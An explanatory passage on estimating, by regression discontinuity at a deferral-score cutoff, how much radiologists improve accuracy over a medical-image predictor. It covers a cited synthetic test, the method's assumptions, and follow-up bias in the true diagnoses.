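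Sometimes the predictor's answers for deferred cases are missing, perhaps because a vendor will not release them to an auditor. The hospital can then compare cases just above and below the cutoff, which economists call *regression discontinuity*. Suppose the rule defers every scan with a deferral score of at least 0.60. Scans that score 0.59 and 0.61 should be about equally hard, but the predictor labels those at 0.59 and a radiologist reads those at 0.61. If accuracy jumps from 80% to 88% at the cutoff, the radiologist's gain there is 8 percentage points.

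A hospital needs this number to adjust its cutoff. If the score ranks cases well and the fee is 0.05, the hospital should defer more when the gain is 8 points and less when it is 2 points. The estimate does not measure the gain for cases far from the cutoff.

In a synthetic test, Palomba and colleagues found that deferring cases at the cutoff lowered accuracy when the system deferred at least 70% of cases and raised it when the system deferred at most 40%. Overall accuracy was highest between those two rates, as expected when deferral carries no penalty. On real datasets, most of the estimates were too uncertain to use, partly because few cases lie close to any one cutoff, which would also be true at a small clinic.

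The method needs two main assumptions. The first is that nothing relevant changes abruptly at the cutoff except who answers. This would fail if the hospital also ordered an extra scan for every deferred patient, or if staff could adjust scores to keep cases away from the radiologists. The second is that deferring one case does not affect the result of another. This fails if radiologists get tired, since each extra scan may make mistakes on the others more likely. An estimate from a quiet month may then be wrong for a busy one.

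Both versions of the method also need true diagnoses for the cases they compare. If radiologists send many deferred patients for biopsy while the predictor's cases get no follow-up, the hospital will find more of one group's mistakes than the other's. Comparing scans close to the cutoff does not fix this, because the follow-up also changes at the cutoff. The hospital would have to follow up a random sample of patients from both groups in the same way.
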